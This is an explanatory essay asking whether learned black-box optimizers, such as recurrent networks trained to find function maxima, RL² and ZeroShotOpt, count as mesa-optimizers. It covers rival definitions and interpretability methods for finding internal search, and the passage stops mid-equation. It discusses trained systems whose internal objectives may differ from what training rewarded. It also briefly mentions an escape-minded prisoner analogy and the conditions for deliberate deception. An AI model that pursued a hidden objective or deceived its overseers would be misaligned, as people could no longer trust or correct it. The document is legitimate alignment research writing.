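# Learned Black-Box Optimizers as Cases of Mesa-Optimization

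## Black-box optimization and the networks trained to do it

A learned black-box optimizer is a neural network trained on thousands or millions of functions to search for the maximum of a new one. "Black-box" means that the optimizer can evaluate the function at points it chooses but has no formula or derivatives for it. Scientists and engineers use black-box optimization, with hand-written programs or trained networks, when each evaluation takes a lot of time or money, as a chemical synthesis or a long simulation does. The trained networks also interest AI safety researchers because they look like plain cases of mesa-optimization, in which training produces a model that is itself an optimizer and whose own objective may differ from the one that training rewarded. How good a case they are depends partly on how much of the search happens inside the network, which varies greatly among existing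 designs.

### The loop and its classical solution

*ZeroShotOpt* (Meindl, Tian et al., 2025) describes a researcher who is looking for the most effective formulation of a drug and can run at most fifty trials. The researcher can vary the dosage, the delivery rate and the accompanying compounds, but nobody knows how these interact. Testing every combination is impossible, since just four settings at ten levels each make 10,000 combinations.

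The unknown target function f gives the efficacy f(x) of each formulation x. *Learning to Learn for Global Optimization of Black Box Functions* (Chen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reduces any method for such a problem to one loop. The optimizer proposes a query point x_t, observes a result y_t (the value f(x_t), perhaps with measurement noise), updates its memory, and proposes again. The history is the set of points queried so far and their results. The horizon is the number of queries available, here fifty. Regret is the gap between the best achievable value and the value obtained, for one query or summed over a run. Much of the literature minimizes the target function instead of maximizing it, but flipping the function's sign turns one problem into the other.

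Bayesian optimization, the standard method when trials are few, proposes each new point in two steps. First, a surrogate, a statistical model fitted to past trials, predicts the target function's value at every untried point and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. An acquisition function then combines the prediction and uncertainty into a score for how useful a trial at each point would be, and the optimizer queries the point with the highest score.

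The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The function's values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution, and a formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two points correlate. The kernel's length scale parameter controls how far apart two points must be before their values can differ much. Conditioning the process on the history gives a mean and a standard deviation at each untried point. The standard deviation is small near earlier trials and grows with distance from them.

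A common acquisition function is expected improvement:

EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − best so far, 0)]

Suppose the best efficacy so far is 70. The surrogate predicts that formulation A is equally likely to score 69 or 73, and that formulation B is equally likely to score 50 or 80. A has the higher average, 71 against 65. But its expected improvement is only ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5, while B's is ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5, so the rule picks B. A result of 50 would use up only one trial, because the researcher would still have the formulation that scored 70.

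For a normal prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and with b for the best value so far, the expectation has a closed form:

EI = (μ − b)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ

Here Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal. The score rises with both μ and σ, so it balances exploiting promising regions against exploring unknown ones. Other rules balance these differently: an upper confidence bound adds a multiple of σ to μ, and Thompson sampling draws one plausible function from the surrogate and queries its peak.

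Bayesian optimization has known weaknesses. Its performance depends on the choice of kernel and acquisition function, and the best choice varies from problem to problem. At every step it refits the surrogate and maximizes the acquisition function, and the computing time for exact Gaussian-process inference grows with the cube of the number of observations. Expected improvement is also myopic because it scores each trial as if it were the last.

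### A recurrent network in place of both parts

The idea of learning the optimizer came from work on training neural networks with gradients. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil et al., 2016) trained a small network to replace the hand-designed update rules used to train other neural networks. The learned optimizer beat those rules on problems similar to the ones it was trained on. It also worked on somewhat larger target networks, but failed when the target network used a different activation function. It received the gradient at every step, which gave it a local direction of improvement that a black-box optimizer does not have.

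Chen and colleagues took the gradient away and let a recurrent network, one that processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory along, do the whole job. Their update rule is a single line:

h_t, x_t = RNN_θ(h_{t−1}, x_{t−1}, y_{t−1})

The network takes in its previous memory state h, the last query and the last result, and outputs a new memory state and the next query. The weights θ stay fixed during use, and only h changes. The network has no separate surrogate and no acquisition function to maximize. If anything in it serves the same functions, it is contained in θ and h and was not designed by hand. Chen and colleagues tried two kinds of recurrent network, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) and a differentiable neural computer (DNC), which adds an external memory that the network can read and write.

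Training a network across many functions, so that it can handle a new one without further training, goes by the name of meta-training. The training functions here were random draws from a Gaussian process. The same object that serves as a surrogate in Bayesian optimization thus served as a generator of practice problems, in unlimited supply. For each drawn function the network made a full run of T queries, and training adjusted θ to raise the average total

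J(θ) = E[f(x_1) + f(x_2) + … + f(x_T)]

The sum comes from Andrychowicz and colleagues, who found that the final value alone gives too little information about the steps that led to it. Maximizing the sum is equivalent to minimizing expected cumulative regret. Chen and colleagues also trained on scores that reward improvement over the best value so far.

The weights affect the total through every step of the run. They determine the first query, the target function f turns that query into a result, the result enters the memory, and the memory influences every later query. Because the experimenters generated f, they could compute its derivatives, differentiate the total through the entire run, and follow the gradient with respect to θ. The network can also learn to explore this way, because an early query with a poor value still raises the total if its result leads to better queries later,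 and the gradient includes that later effect. The derivatives of f are needed only during training, and the trained network receives only the function's values.

The 2016 experiments used a training horizon of 30 queries. The 2017 conference version, *Learning to Learn without Gradient Descent by Gradient Descent*, gradually lengthened the horizon from 10 queries to 100.

Chen and colleagues compared the networks mainly with Spearmint, then one of the most common packages for Bayesian optimization. On new functions from the training distribution, Spearmint had the advantage of using the exact Gaussian process that generated them, and it usually did better in low dimensions. The networks did better from six dimensions up. Chen and colleagues suspected that global search in a larger space is too hard to do well in so few steps, so even a correctly specified Bayesian method performs below its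 best.

Tests on functions unlike those in training are better evidence about whether the networks have general search ability. One test kept the Gaussian process but changed the length scale from the 0.3 used in training to values between 0.03 and 0.9. The performance of most of the networks rose and fell in much the same way as that of a version of Spearmint fixed at the training length scale, as if they too had learned one fixed assumption about smoothness. Results on five standard benchmark functions were similar. Within the training horizon, the networks were competitive on four. On the fifth, a rapidly oscillating one-dimensional function, the networks and the fixed Spearmint both failed to find a good peak, and only the version of Spearmint that estimates the length scale from the data succeeded. The networks were also competitive on a small control problem, which was to place two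 repelling objects so that falling particles pass through high-reward regions.

The 2017 version added two more packages, TPE, which models where good and bad settings tend to lie, and SMAC, which uses a random forest as its surrogate. The networks compared favorably with these packages at tuning the settings of machine-learning models, up to the training horizon. They were also much faster than Spearmint, which took 1,422 seconds to propose 50 queries for a six-dimensional benchmark, compared with 0.05 seconds for the DNC and 0.01 seconds for the LSTM.

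On the six-dimensional benchmark and the control problem, the networks led until about the thirtieth query, where their training horizon ended. After that, Spearmint kept improving and overtook them. Chen and colleagues explain that Spearmint, unlike the networks, has a mechanism for continued exploration. Its expected-improvement criterion sends a query to an unexplored region whenever the expected gain is highest there, however late in the run. The networks were trained only on runs that ended at step 30, where late exploration never helps, so they learned to stop exploring by then.

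### What the network learns: a model, a habit or a policy

Later work divides according to which part of the loop the training produces.

The most conservative design learns only the surrogate, usually with a prior-data fitted network (PFN). *α-PFN* (Rakotoarison, Adriaensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how these networks are trained. The designers choose a distribution over synthetic datasets, split each sampled dataset into a visible and a hidden part, and train a transformer to predict a probability distribution over the hidden values from the visible ones. Given the history of a new problem, the trained network makes predictions with uncertainty estimates in a single pass, without refitting. Ordinary code then uses those predictions to compute expected improvement or another hand-written score and searches for the best point. α-PFN also learns to predict the scores for a family of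 information-gain acquisition functions that are slow to compute, but it still leaves the search over points to ordinary code.

A surrogate of this kind does not have to be trained on optimization problems. *Out-of-the-Box Tabular Foundation Models for Bayesian Optimization in Materials Discovery* (2026), from the company Prior Labs and university partners, combines TabPFN, Prior Labs' general network for predicting entries in tables, with hand-written acquisition rules. Across 15 replayed campaigns in materials science and chemistry, the top-ranked of 56 method combinations on each of the two benchmarks used TabPFN. The best acquisition rule differed between the benchmarks, so the results still depended considerably on the part that humans wrote. Replay measures only how quickly a method finds the good entries in an existing record. In one benchmark, a Bayesian optimizer had guided four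 of the five original campaigns, which may favor methods that behave like one.

A second group of researchers trains networks to imitate existing optimizers. They run hand-written algorithms on many functions, record the histories, and train a transformer to predict each next query from what came before. Plain imitation copies bad algorithms along with good ones. OptFormer, an early system of this kind, had the user name the algorithm to imitate. *Reinforced In-Context Black-Box Optimization* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2024) instead labels each step of a recorded run with the total regret over the remaining steps. The network learns what low-regret and high-regret runs look like, and the user then prompts it for a low-regret run.

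Meindl and colleagues built ZeroShotOpt on the same principle at a much larger scale. They generated 1.6 million functions of 2 to 20 dimensions from Gaussian processes with varied kernels. They ran 12 Bayesian optimizers (six acquisition functions, each with two kernels) on each function, and each run made 10 random queries and 40 chosen by the optimizer. Producing the roughly 20 million trajectories took about 150,000 processor-hours. They then trained a transformer with 200 million parameters to predict the next query from the history, the length of the run and the run's regret relative to the other methods on the same function. In use, the operator sets the regret to zero, which amounts to requesting a run as good as the best of the twelve.

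The table gives mean scores after 50 evaluations, on a scale where 1 is the optimum. The training data did not include the synthetic benchmarks or the hyperparameter-tuning tasks.

| Test functions | ZeroShotOpt | Best Bayesian optimizer | ZeroShotOpt's rank among 16 untuned methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| New draws from the training generator | 0.647 | 0.629 | 1 |
| Standard synthetic benchmarks | 0.881 | 0.878 | 1 |
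| Hyperparameter tuning on real datasets | 0.885 | 0.915 | 7 |

The network's lead on the synthetic benchmarks is smaller than the spread between repeated runs, so it is fairer to say that it matches the best of the other optimizers than that it beats them. On hyperparameter tuning, the network ranked in the middle, and further training on such tasks raised its score to 0.913. The ranking of the Bayesian acquisition functions also changed, and the one that did best on tuning had been among the weaker ones on synthetic functions. A user who does not know in advance which optimizer suits the problem may reasonably prefer a network that is rarely far behind the best.

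At each step, ZeroShotOpt's network narrows a continuous space to four candidate queries and predicts a distribution of values for each. A hand-written expected-improvement rule then picks one of the four. This matters for any claim that the network itself is the optimizer, because the final comparison among options happens outside the network.

The remaining design, which Chen and colleagues began with, is a policy trained end to end on the results of its own queries. When derivatives of the training functions are unavailable, designers usually use reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that led to high reward. Neural Acquisition Processes, a 2023 system, trained a transformer this way, with an added prediction task to aid training. *In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback* (Blumer, Martinelli and Kaski, 2026) trains a policy for cumulative reward over the full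 run and gives it side information that may be wrong. Such policies typically choose from a finite list of candidates at each round rather than from the whole search space.

These differences in training affect what a network could be said to pursue. Training rewards a PFN for accurate prediction and an imitator for matching a record, although the regret label ties that record to results. Only end-to-end training selects the weights directly for finding high values of f, so this design best fits the idea of an optimizer produced by an optimizer.

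### The field in late 2026

Recent methods blur the division. *IQS-BO* (Geminiani and Klein, 2026) trains a transformer as a classifier. Given a history and a set of candidate points, the network learns to predict the probability that each candidate has the highest value in the set. The correct answer is easy to obtain because the experimenters know each synthetic function and can evaluate it everywhere. The network is not trained to imitate an earlier optimizer or rewarded for a whole run, yet it selects the query directly, with no acquisition function. Although its training score has no term for uncertainty or exploration, its queries range over unexplored regions when data are scarce and later gather around the best observations. On three-dimensional problems, ZeroShotOpt and Gaussian-process methods performed about as well when observations were few, but with more observations IQS-BO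 generally reached the best or nearly the best final values. *In-Context Batch Black-Box Optimization via Flow Matching* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to generate whole batches of queries for laboratories that run many experiments in parallel. Its training examples start from Thompson sampling and move uphill on the known synthetic function, going further when fewer rounds remain. The network takes the remaining fraction of the budget as an input, so a user can specify the horizon, whereas the networks of 2016 were each trained for a single horizon.

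Language models have meanwhile become strong competitors, partly because they can use information that numerical optimizers can't, such as the names of the variables or a relevant paper. *SemanticOpt* (Meindl, Tian and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a language model on more than 100,000 Bayesian-optimization runs, many with a written description of the problem attached. It also uses expected improvement to make the final choice, here between two proposals from the model. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gave a general-purpose language model, with no specialized training, a workspace in which it could write and run code between queries. The agent outscored the best conventional optimizer in four of five domains (synthetic functions, hyperparameter tuning, chip layout and molecular design) but lost on database tuning, 0.525 to 0.660. It won on the synthetic functions,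 0.661 to 0.592, even though it had no description of the problem there. An agent of this kind may run a Gaussian process in a script it wrote, which puts the search in readable code outside the network's weights. The small networks that Chen, Hoffman and colleagues trained are no longer the strongest black-box optimizers, but they remain an unusually clean case to study because everything between the last result and the next query happens inside one trained network.

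## What mesa-optimization means and whether a trained optimizer qualifies

The recurrent networks of Chen, Hoffman and colleagues clearly optimize in the everyday sense, since they find high values of functions that were not in their training. It is less clear that they fit the narrower idea of mesa-optimization. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), where they set learned optimizers aside in one passage and cite them as evidence in others.

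### Search inside the model

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The space may consist of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that meets this description. The training process, which they call the base optimizer, meets it too, because it searches through possible weights for ones that score well on the base objective. One search thus produces another, and each has its own criterion:

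θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the weights, π_θ for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that the weights produce, O_base for the base objective and O_mesa for the model's internal objective. The formula assumes that the model finds the best policy according to O_mesa. O_mesa affects the training score only through that policy, so training can produce any internal objective that leads to good scores on the training problems.

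For the network of Chen and colleagues, the outer maximization certainly took place: training raised J(θ), the average total of the values found in a run. The inner one is in doubt. A Bayesian optimization program chooses its next query by computing x_t = argmax_x EI(x), and anyone can find that step in the code. The network's update rule contains no such step. The network would be a mesa-optimizer if the computation inside it amounted to

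x_t = argmax_x u_θ(x, history)

for some score u_θ that the weights encode. It would not be one if the weights turned histories into good queries in some other way.

A trained network could reliably find peaks without running an optimization algorithm itself, so good results do not show that it is a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but runs no optimization algorithm. The optimizer was the person who searched through possible designs for one that would hold water. Similarly, training optimizes an ordinary image classifier for low error, but the classifier does not, in general, optimize anything itself.

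Hubinger and colleagues use a separate term, the behavioral objective, for the goal a system appears to pursue, judging by its actions. Every system has one, even a bottle cap, whose behavioral objective is to behave like a bottle cap. A learned optimizer's is much more informative, roughly "find high values of f", but it doesn't show whether the optimizer uses any such criterion internally.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained why the definition depends on internal structure. A model that searches and a model that applies a set of heuristics can behave identically on the training problems but differently on new ones. Predicting which of them training will produce therefore requires some idea of what each looks like inside. Relying on internal structure also makes the definition hard to apply. When asked how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger answered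 "I have no idea" and guessed that most systems of the time were not.

An objective can be "explicitly represented" under a misleading name. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, described a badly written maze program in which a variable named "my_utility" holds the length of the path and a function named "my_maximizer" minimizes it, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the program's objective is the shortest path, whatever the labels suggest. The internal objective is the criterion the search actually optimizes, and finding it in a network requires understanding the whole mechanism.

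### Optimization as the task and as a means

In section 1.1 of their paper, Hubinger and colleagues distinguish mesa-optimization from meta-optimization, "in which the task itself is optimization". "Meta" is Greek for above, and they chose "mesa" to mean below. A meta-optimizer sits above an ordinary training process and improves it. Their example is a meta-learning system that helps to tune gradient descent, for which they cite Andrychowicz and colleagues. They grant that the result is a kind of learned optimizer but say that it is not the kind that concerns them. They reserve the term "mesa-optimization" for cases where a model performs optimization "because it is instrumentally useful for solving the given task".

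On a plain reading, this rules out learned black-box optimizers. The designers wanted an optimizer, trained for one and got one.

Elsewhere in the paper, Hubinger and colleagues treat the same research as evidence that training could produce mesa-optimizers. A few paragraphs earlier, they discuss agents whose designers built in planning procedures, and suggest that training could produce such an agent without any built-in search. In support, they cite Andrychowicz and colleagues and the RL² method as demonstrations that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. In section 5, they write that meta-learning can also work by making use of mesa-optimization, and that research such as RL² was the closest at the time to producing mesa-optimizers. In their glossary, they define a mesa-optimizer as a learned algorithm that is itself an optimizer, regardless of whether anyone wanted one.

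These passages are easier to reconcile if we distinguish two places where a learned black-box optimizer could be optimizing. One is the sequence of queries, which is the task the designers set. The other is the calculation that picks each query, which nobody specified. If the network picks a query by internally scoring many candidate points and taking the best, that search is a means to the task, and it fits the definition even with meta-optimization excluded.

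### RL²: a learning algorithm in the activations

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trains a reinforcement-learning agent so that it can then adapt to a new environment with its weights fixed. The method was a response to the slowness of ordinary reinforcement learning. The best agents of the time needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of nonstop play to master one Atari game, while a human player needed about two hours.

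In each training trial, a recurrent network acts in a randomly chosen environment for a fixed number of episodes. At each step it receives the current state, its last action, the last reward and a marker for the end of an episode. Its memory carries over between episodes and is reset before the next trial. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over the whole trial. The best actions differ between environments, and the input doesn't identify the environment, so the network can score well only if it uses early rewards to choose later actions.

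After training, the weights of RL² stay fixed and all further adaptation happens in the activations. Duan and colleagues describe a slow learning algorithm that sets the weights and a fast one that the weights encode. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this division as theoretical, because RL² is a single recurrent network with no separate part for either kind of learning.

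The simplest test of RL² was the multi-armed bandit, in which each of k arms gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. This is a small black-box optimization problem with k points instead of a continuous space and noisy values instead of exact ones. The training score is also similar, a total over the whole run. The main hand-designed method used for comparison was the Gittins index, a rule that computes a number for each arm from its record and pulls the arm with the highest number. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, the average total reward was 6.7 for RL², 6.6 for the Gittins rule and 5.0 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² did worse than the Gittins rule, 438.9 to 463.7.

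To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture to imitate recorded runs of the Gittins rule. The imitator performed as well as the rule, so the shortfall came from the slow training algorithm, not the network's capacity. The result also shows why the 2019 definition is hard to apply. The Gittins rule is an optimizer by that definition because it scores each of 50 arms by an explicit index and takes the best. But we can't tell from the imitator's rewards whether it also computes and compares 50 indices or does something else that usually leads to the same arm.

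Duan and colleagues also trained agents on small random environments with ten states and five actions, and on mazes seen through a simulated camera. In the small environments, RL² beat every hand-designed method over 10 episodes (156.2 against 150.2 for the best of them) but lost to some of them over 100. They think it did well in short trials, which gave too few observations to estimate the environment properly, because it stopped exploring sooner.

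### Three conditions and six systems

Three conditions from the discussion so far are easy to confuse: the trained model searches internally, it represents the objective of that search, and its designers did not set out to produce an optimizer. The table applies these conditions to six systems. "Unknown" means that the system's design and behavior don't settle whether a condition holds. Researchers have since looked inside some networks of these kinds.

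| System | Searches inside the trained model? | Represents an objective there? | Did nobody ask for an optimizer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written Bayesian optimizer | No trained model; the program searches | No; the program contains it | No, a programmer wrote one |
| Learned surrogate with a fixed rule | Not by design; ordinary code searches | Not by design; the code contains it | No |
| ZeroShotOpt | Unknown; code makes the last comparison | Unknown; the last criterion is in the code | No |
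| Chen and colleagues' network | Unknown | Unknown | No for the run of queries, yes for any search within one choice |
| RL² | Unknown | Unknown | No in the 2016 experiments, but it could arise unasked |
| Chess network without built-in search | Plausible | Plausible | Yes |

The hand-written program is an optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer, because training did not produce it. The learned surrogate is an example of what Hubinger and colleagues call hard-coded optimization, in which the trained part scores candidates and ordinary code searches through them. They expect this to make it less useful for the trained part to learn its own search.

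ZeroShotOpt is harder to classify. Meindl and colleagues divide each dimension into 2,000 intervals, so a ten-dimensional problem has about 10^33 possible queries. The network narrows these to four candidates, and the hand-written rule picks one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest measuring optimization power by the number of times a system halves the space of options. By that measure, the network does about 108 of the 110 halvings and the rule does 2. A network that named four points at random would make the same reduction, so the count is meaningful only because the proposals are good. It shows that most of the selection happens in the network, but not that the network selects by searching, since the searching may have been done during training.

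Hubinger and colleagues expect that when training uses far more computation than running the model, most of the optimization will happen in training and leave behind well-tuned heuristics. This gives some reason to suspect that ZeroShotOpt learned heuristics rather than search. Its training took a great deal of computation, but the trained network takes only 0.4 to 5.6 seconds per query, depending on the dimension, while the best Bayesian optimizer on the same functions takes 31 to 93 seconds. However, Hubinger and colleagues also argue that varied tasks favor learned search, and learned optimizers train on very varied tasks. They also expect recurrent networks and networks with a readable and writable memory, both of which Chen and colleagues used, to be more likely than others to become mesa-optimizers, because they can save intermediate results.

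RL² also shows that whether anyone asked for a learning algorithm can depend on the experiment rather than the network. Duan and colleagues set out to produce one. The AI safety company Conjecture argues in *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) that the same thing happens by default. It lists four ingredients: observations that correlate with reward, observations that correlate with past actions, a memory that persists, and a distribution of tasks. Most reinforcement learning has all four. Even a single maze becomes a distribution of tasks if the starting position varies. An agent trained for some practical job could therefore end up running a learning algorithm that nobody requested.

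Conjecture does not regard such learning as dangerous in itself and keeps it apart from learned planning, for which it finds only weak evidence. Its main theoretical argument starts from the distribution over actions that training pushes such an agent toward:

P(a | history) = ∫ P(a | ψ, history) P(ψ | history) dψ

Here a is the best action and ψ stands for the unknown facts about the current task. An agent could approximate the integral by imagining a few likely versions of ψ, working out the best action in each, and weighing the answers. This would resemble planning. In black-box optimization ψ is the target function f, and an agent that imagined only one version of f would be doing Thompson sampling. But Conjecture acknowledges that an agent might instead learn heuristics that approximate the whole integral at once.

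The chess network comes closest to what Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. The strongest chess programs they discuss combine a trained network with a tree search written by programmers. They suggest that a network trained to play well without this added search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search itself. Its designers would have trained it to make good moves, and it would have learned to search because searching helps find them.

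### Whether a search over real queries counts

A run of fifty queries looks like a search regardless of what happens inside the network, because it goes through a space of options and uses each option's score to guide later choices. It is harder to say that the network searches "internally", because the scores come from f, which is outside the network, in a laboratory or another program.

Gradient descent is the best precedent for counting a trained black-box optimizer as a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call learning algorithms optimizers, and gradient descent, like the trained network, tries one point at a time and needs feedback on each before choosing the next. If the optimizing system in gradient descent is the training program together with its loss function, then by analogy the system here could be the network together with the target function f. The run would then be a search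 inside that system, with f as its objective.

But counting f as part of the system makes the condition too easy to meet. A program that queries the same fifty grid points for every function and reports the best would qualify, because together with f it searches a space of options by an explicit score, even though the program does not choose where to look. Including f also removes what made the definition interesting for safety, because the user supplies f, so it cannot be a criterion that the network acquired in training and that might differ from what training rewarded.

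It seems better to apply the definition to what happens between one result and the next query. Even this is slightly too strict for a recurrent network, whose memory lets it spread a single calculation over several steps. For example, a network could narrow its candidates a little after each result, which would be internal search even though no single step contained all of it.

### Rival definitions

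Several researchers think the emphasis on search is a mistake. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski objected that Hubinger and colleagues had restricted optimization to selection, in which a system picks from options it can evaluate. He said they had left out control, in which a system steers toward a result, as a thermostat does. A controller need not represent the result it steers toward. Demski considers both ideas meaningful and does not want to limit the word "optimization" to one of them.

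Demski's later essay *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021) applies the distinction to trained models. A mesa-searcher runs an internal optimization algorithm, as in the 2019 definition. A mesa-controller is any trained system that effectively steers toward an objective, whether by search, simple feedback or memorized strategies. The main argument for the broader term is that two equally effective systems are equally worrying, whatever algorithm each runs. Demski also doubts that "search" has a clear boundary, because methods range gradually from brute-force search to heuristic search, to methods such as Newton's that exploit a problem's structure, to solving the problem directly with calculus, to decision trees and finally to lookup tables.

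Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this definition covers every highly competent policy. Demski then proposed that a mesa-controller must not be totally myopic, but he did not settle what "totally myopic" means. Chen and colleagues' network would presumably meet this requirement, since training rewarded early queries for making better later queries possible. A surrogate that only makes predictions about f would not meet it.

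Demski also considers a definition based on explicit values, under which a system qualifies if it represents its objective separately from its knowledge of the world and combines the two. The rationale is that without such a representation, little would make a system err repeatedly in the same direction. Methods with a learned surrogate separate the two by design, but the network holds only the knowledge, while the objective is in the hand-written rule. The recurrent networks are not designed to separate them, although training might have done so.

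Marius Hobbhahn and Pierre Peigné accept that search matters but doubt that anyone will find it as a distinct part of a network. In *Clarifying mesa-optimization* (2023), they compare a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move. The grandmaster probably relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower analysis, so the move approximates the result of a search without one taking place. They expect networks to use a messy stack of such heuristics because a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, and repeating a search step many times would take up space with a copy in layer after layer. They cite the Go program AlphaGo Zero as an example of how well a network can do without a built-in search. Without its tree search, it kept an Elo rating of 3,055, above the best human players. They add that the network could be simulating moves or using heuristics that approximate simulation.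 They think mesa-optimization comes in degrees and that existing models already do a little of it.

They also say that their arguments would need rethinking for networks with more recurrence. The networks of Chen and colleagues are recurrent, but the recurrence runs from one query to the next. The network still produces each query in one pass, with a fixed amount of computation. The argument about space therefore still largely applies to the choice of a single query, but it applies less well to a whole run.

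In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), Matthew Barnett argues that the 2019 definition excludes the cases that matter. He says it does not fit even humans, the standard example of a mesa-optimizer, because most human decisions involve little explicit comparison of options. It also excludes a simple network that has learned to walk toward the nearest key in a maze because keys led to reward in training. This network only applies a heuristic, but it can still competently pursue the wrong thing. Barnett prefers the term "malign generalization", which describes the harmful outcome without assuming anything about the mechanism.

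In reply to Barnett's complaint, one commenter described three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all day, Carol never does, and Bob works on it for an hour a day. Bob lives much as Carol does, but the guards should treat him like Alice. By this argument, a system that does some explicit optimization warrants the same concern as one that does it constantly. A commenter who co-wrote the 2019 paper was willing to drop the claim that agents are optimizers and keep only the claim that a trained system's goals can differ from the reward that trained it. Another commenter proposed a middle level between Barnett's outcome and a system with search, a world model and a utility function. This level covers systems that it makes sense to describe as having a goal, when that goal differs from the one used in training.

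Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, distinguishes two meanings of the word in *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019). An optimizer can be a program that runs an optimization algorithm, such as a solver for linear optimization problems, or a system that pushes its environment in a direction, such as a simple reinforcement-learning agent that looks up its actions in a table. Each of these examples fits only one meaning. Learned black-box optimizers are unusual because their environment is itself an optimization problem, so steering it well means solving it. According to a reply to Skalse, an optimizer in the problem-solving sense is enough for a mismatch of objectives, because every search has an objective and it may be the wrong one. Deliberate deception would probably require an optimizer that steers the world.

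Being an optimizer is also different from containing one. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a mesa-optimizer is the whole network, not an agent hidden inside it. But a learned optimizer might use internal optimization for only part of its work. For example, it might fit a model of f to the history by reducing prediction error step by step in its activations, then use a fixed rule to turn the fitted model into a query. It would then contain an optimizer whose explicit objective is accurate prediction, and finding that internal search would not reveal what guides the queries.

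### Where the label is literal

Under Demski's broad definition, RL² and the networks of Chen and colleagues are literally mesa-optimizers, because they steer effectively toward high reward or high values over a whole run, and their behavior is enough to show this. For Hobbhahn and Peigné, they are mesa-optimizers to some degree, and the interesting question is how much. Under the explicit-values definition, whether they qualify depends on whether the network keeps its objective separate from its expectations about f. A learned surrogate alone does not clearly qualify under any of these definitions, even when the complete system optimizes very well.

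Under the 2019 definition, a learned black-box optimizer is literally a mesa-optimizer only if the network chooses its queries by searching internally over options and scoring them by a criterion it represents. The quality of the queries can't establish whether it does. Because its designers wanted an optimizer, it is a poor example of unintended optimization. If it does search this way, though, it could still have an objective nobody chose, so it remains relevant to inner alignment. Hubinger and colleagues treat unintended optimization and inner alignment as separate problems, and they say that a mesa-optimizer can have the wrong objective even where its presence is acceptable.

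## What is known about the computation inside trained optimizers

Researchers can't tell from the quality of a network's queries whether it searches internally, so they have to examine its weights and activations. They have done this in some detail for networks that train other networks, transformers that fit regressions, and networks that play games, but much less for learned black-box optimizers.

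### Three grades of evidence

A network might choose each query by scoring candidate points and taking the best, as a Bayesian optimizer does with expected improvement. The weakest evidence for this would be that the network and the Bayesian optimizer propose nearly the same queries from the same histories. Such a match does not show how the network chooses its queries, and it did not for the network that Duan and colleagues trained to imitate the Gittins rule.

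It would be better to find, in the network's activations, the quantities that such an optimizer needs, including the predicted value and uncertainty at untried points, the best value so far, and the score of each candidate. Researchers look for a quantity by training a probe, a small and usually linear model that predicts the quantity from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. For example, the best value so far is part of the history, so a probe might recover it from almost any network that remembers its results.

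The strongest evidence comes from interventions, in which the experimenter changes the represented quantity inside the network, leaves the input alone, and checks whether the network's choice changes as the hypothesis predicts. For example, if raising the internal score of a rejected candidate makes the network choose that candidate, the score helps determine the network's choice.

Showing that an intervention damages performance is weaker evidence of what a component computes than showing that it changes behavior in a predicted way. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) describes an intervention on the neurons of the language model Llama 3.1 70B whose activity correlated most with uncertainty during an exploration task. Even small adjustments left the model unable to do the task effectively. The neurons clearly matter for something, but if they carried the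 uncertainty that guides exploration, raising or lowering their activity should have changed how much the model explored, not just impaired its performance.

Information that can be decoded from a model also may not control its behavior. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tested language models that reason step by step. An intervention strongly changed which answer the model mentioned next, but the eventual answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the intervention. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) adds that probes trained without regularization (a penalty that keeps them simple) tend to pick out features that don't have the expected effect when intervened on.

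### Networks whose rules researchers could write down

*Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues, 2020) studies recurrent networks like those of Andrychowicz and colleagues. At each step, these networks receive a gradient and output a change to one parameter of the model being trained. The researchers trained a separate optimizer for each of four tasks: random linear regressions, a standard two-variable test function, a small classifier with 8,577 parameters and an image classifier with 82,250. On every task, the learned optimizer had a lower average loss over the run than three standard methods, each of which the researchers had tuned by sampling 2,500 settings.

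Researchers examined the networks by holding a network's memory state fixed and plotting the parameter change against the gradient. For plain gradient descent, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. Other familiar techniques change the line in recognizable ways. Momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps, shifts it up or down. Gradient clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens its ends, and a learning-rate schedule changes its slope during the run.

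The trained networks showed all of these patterns. Their memory settled toward a fixed point, a state that stops changing when the gradient is zero. Near that point the memory behaved almost linearly and separated into components that each followed the rule

v_j ← β_j v_j + α_j g + constant

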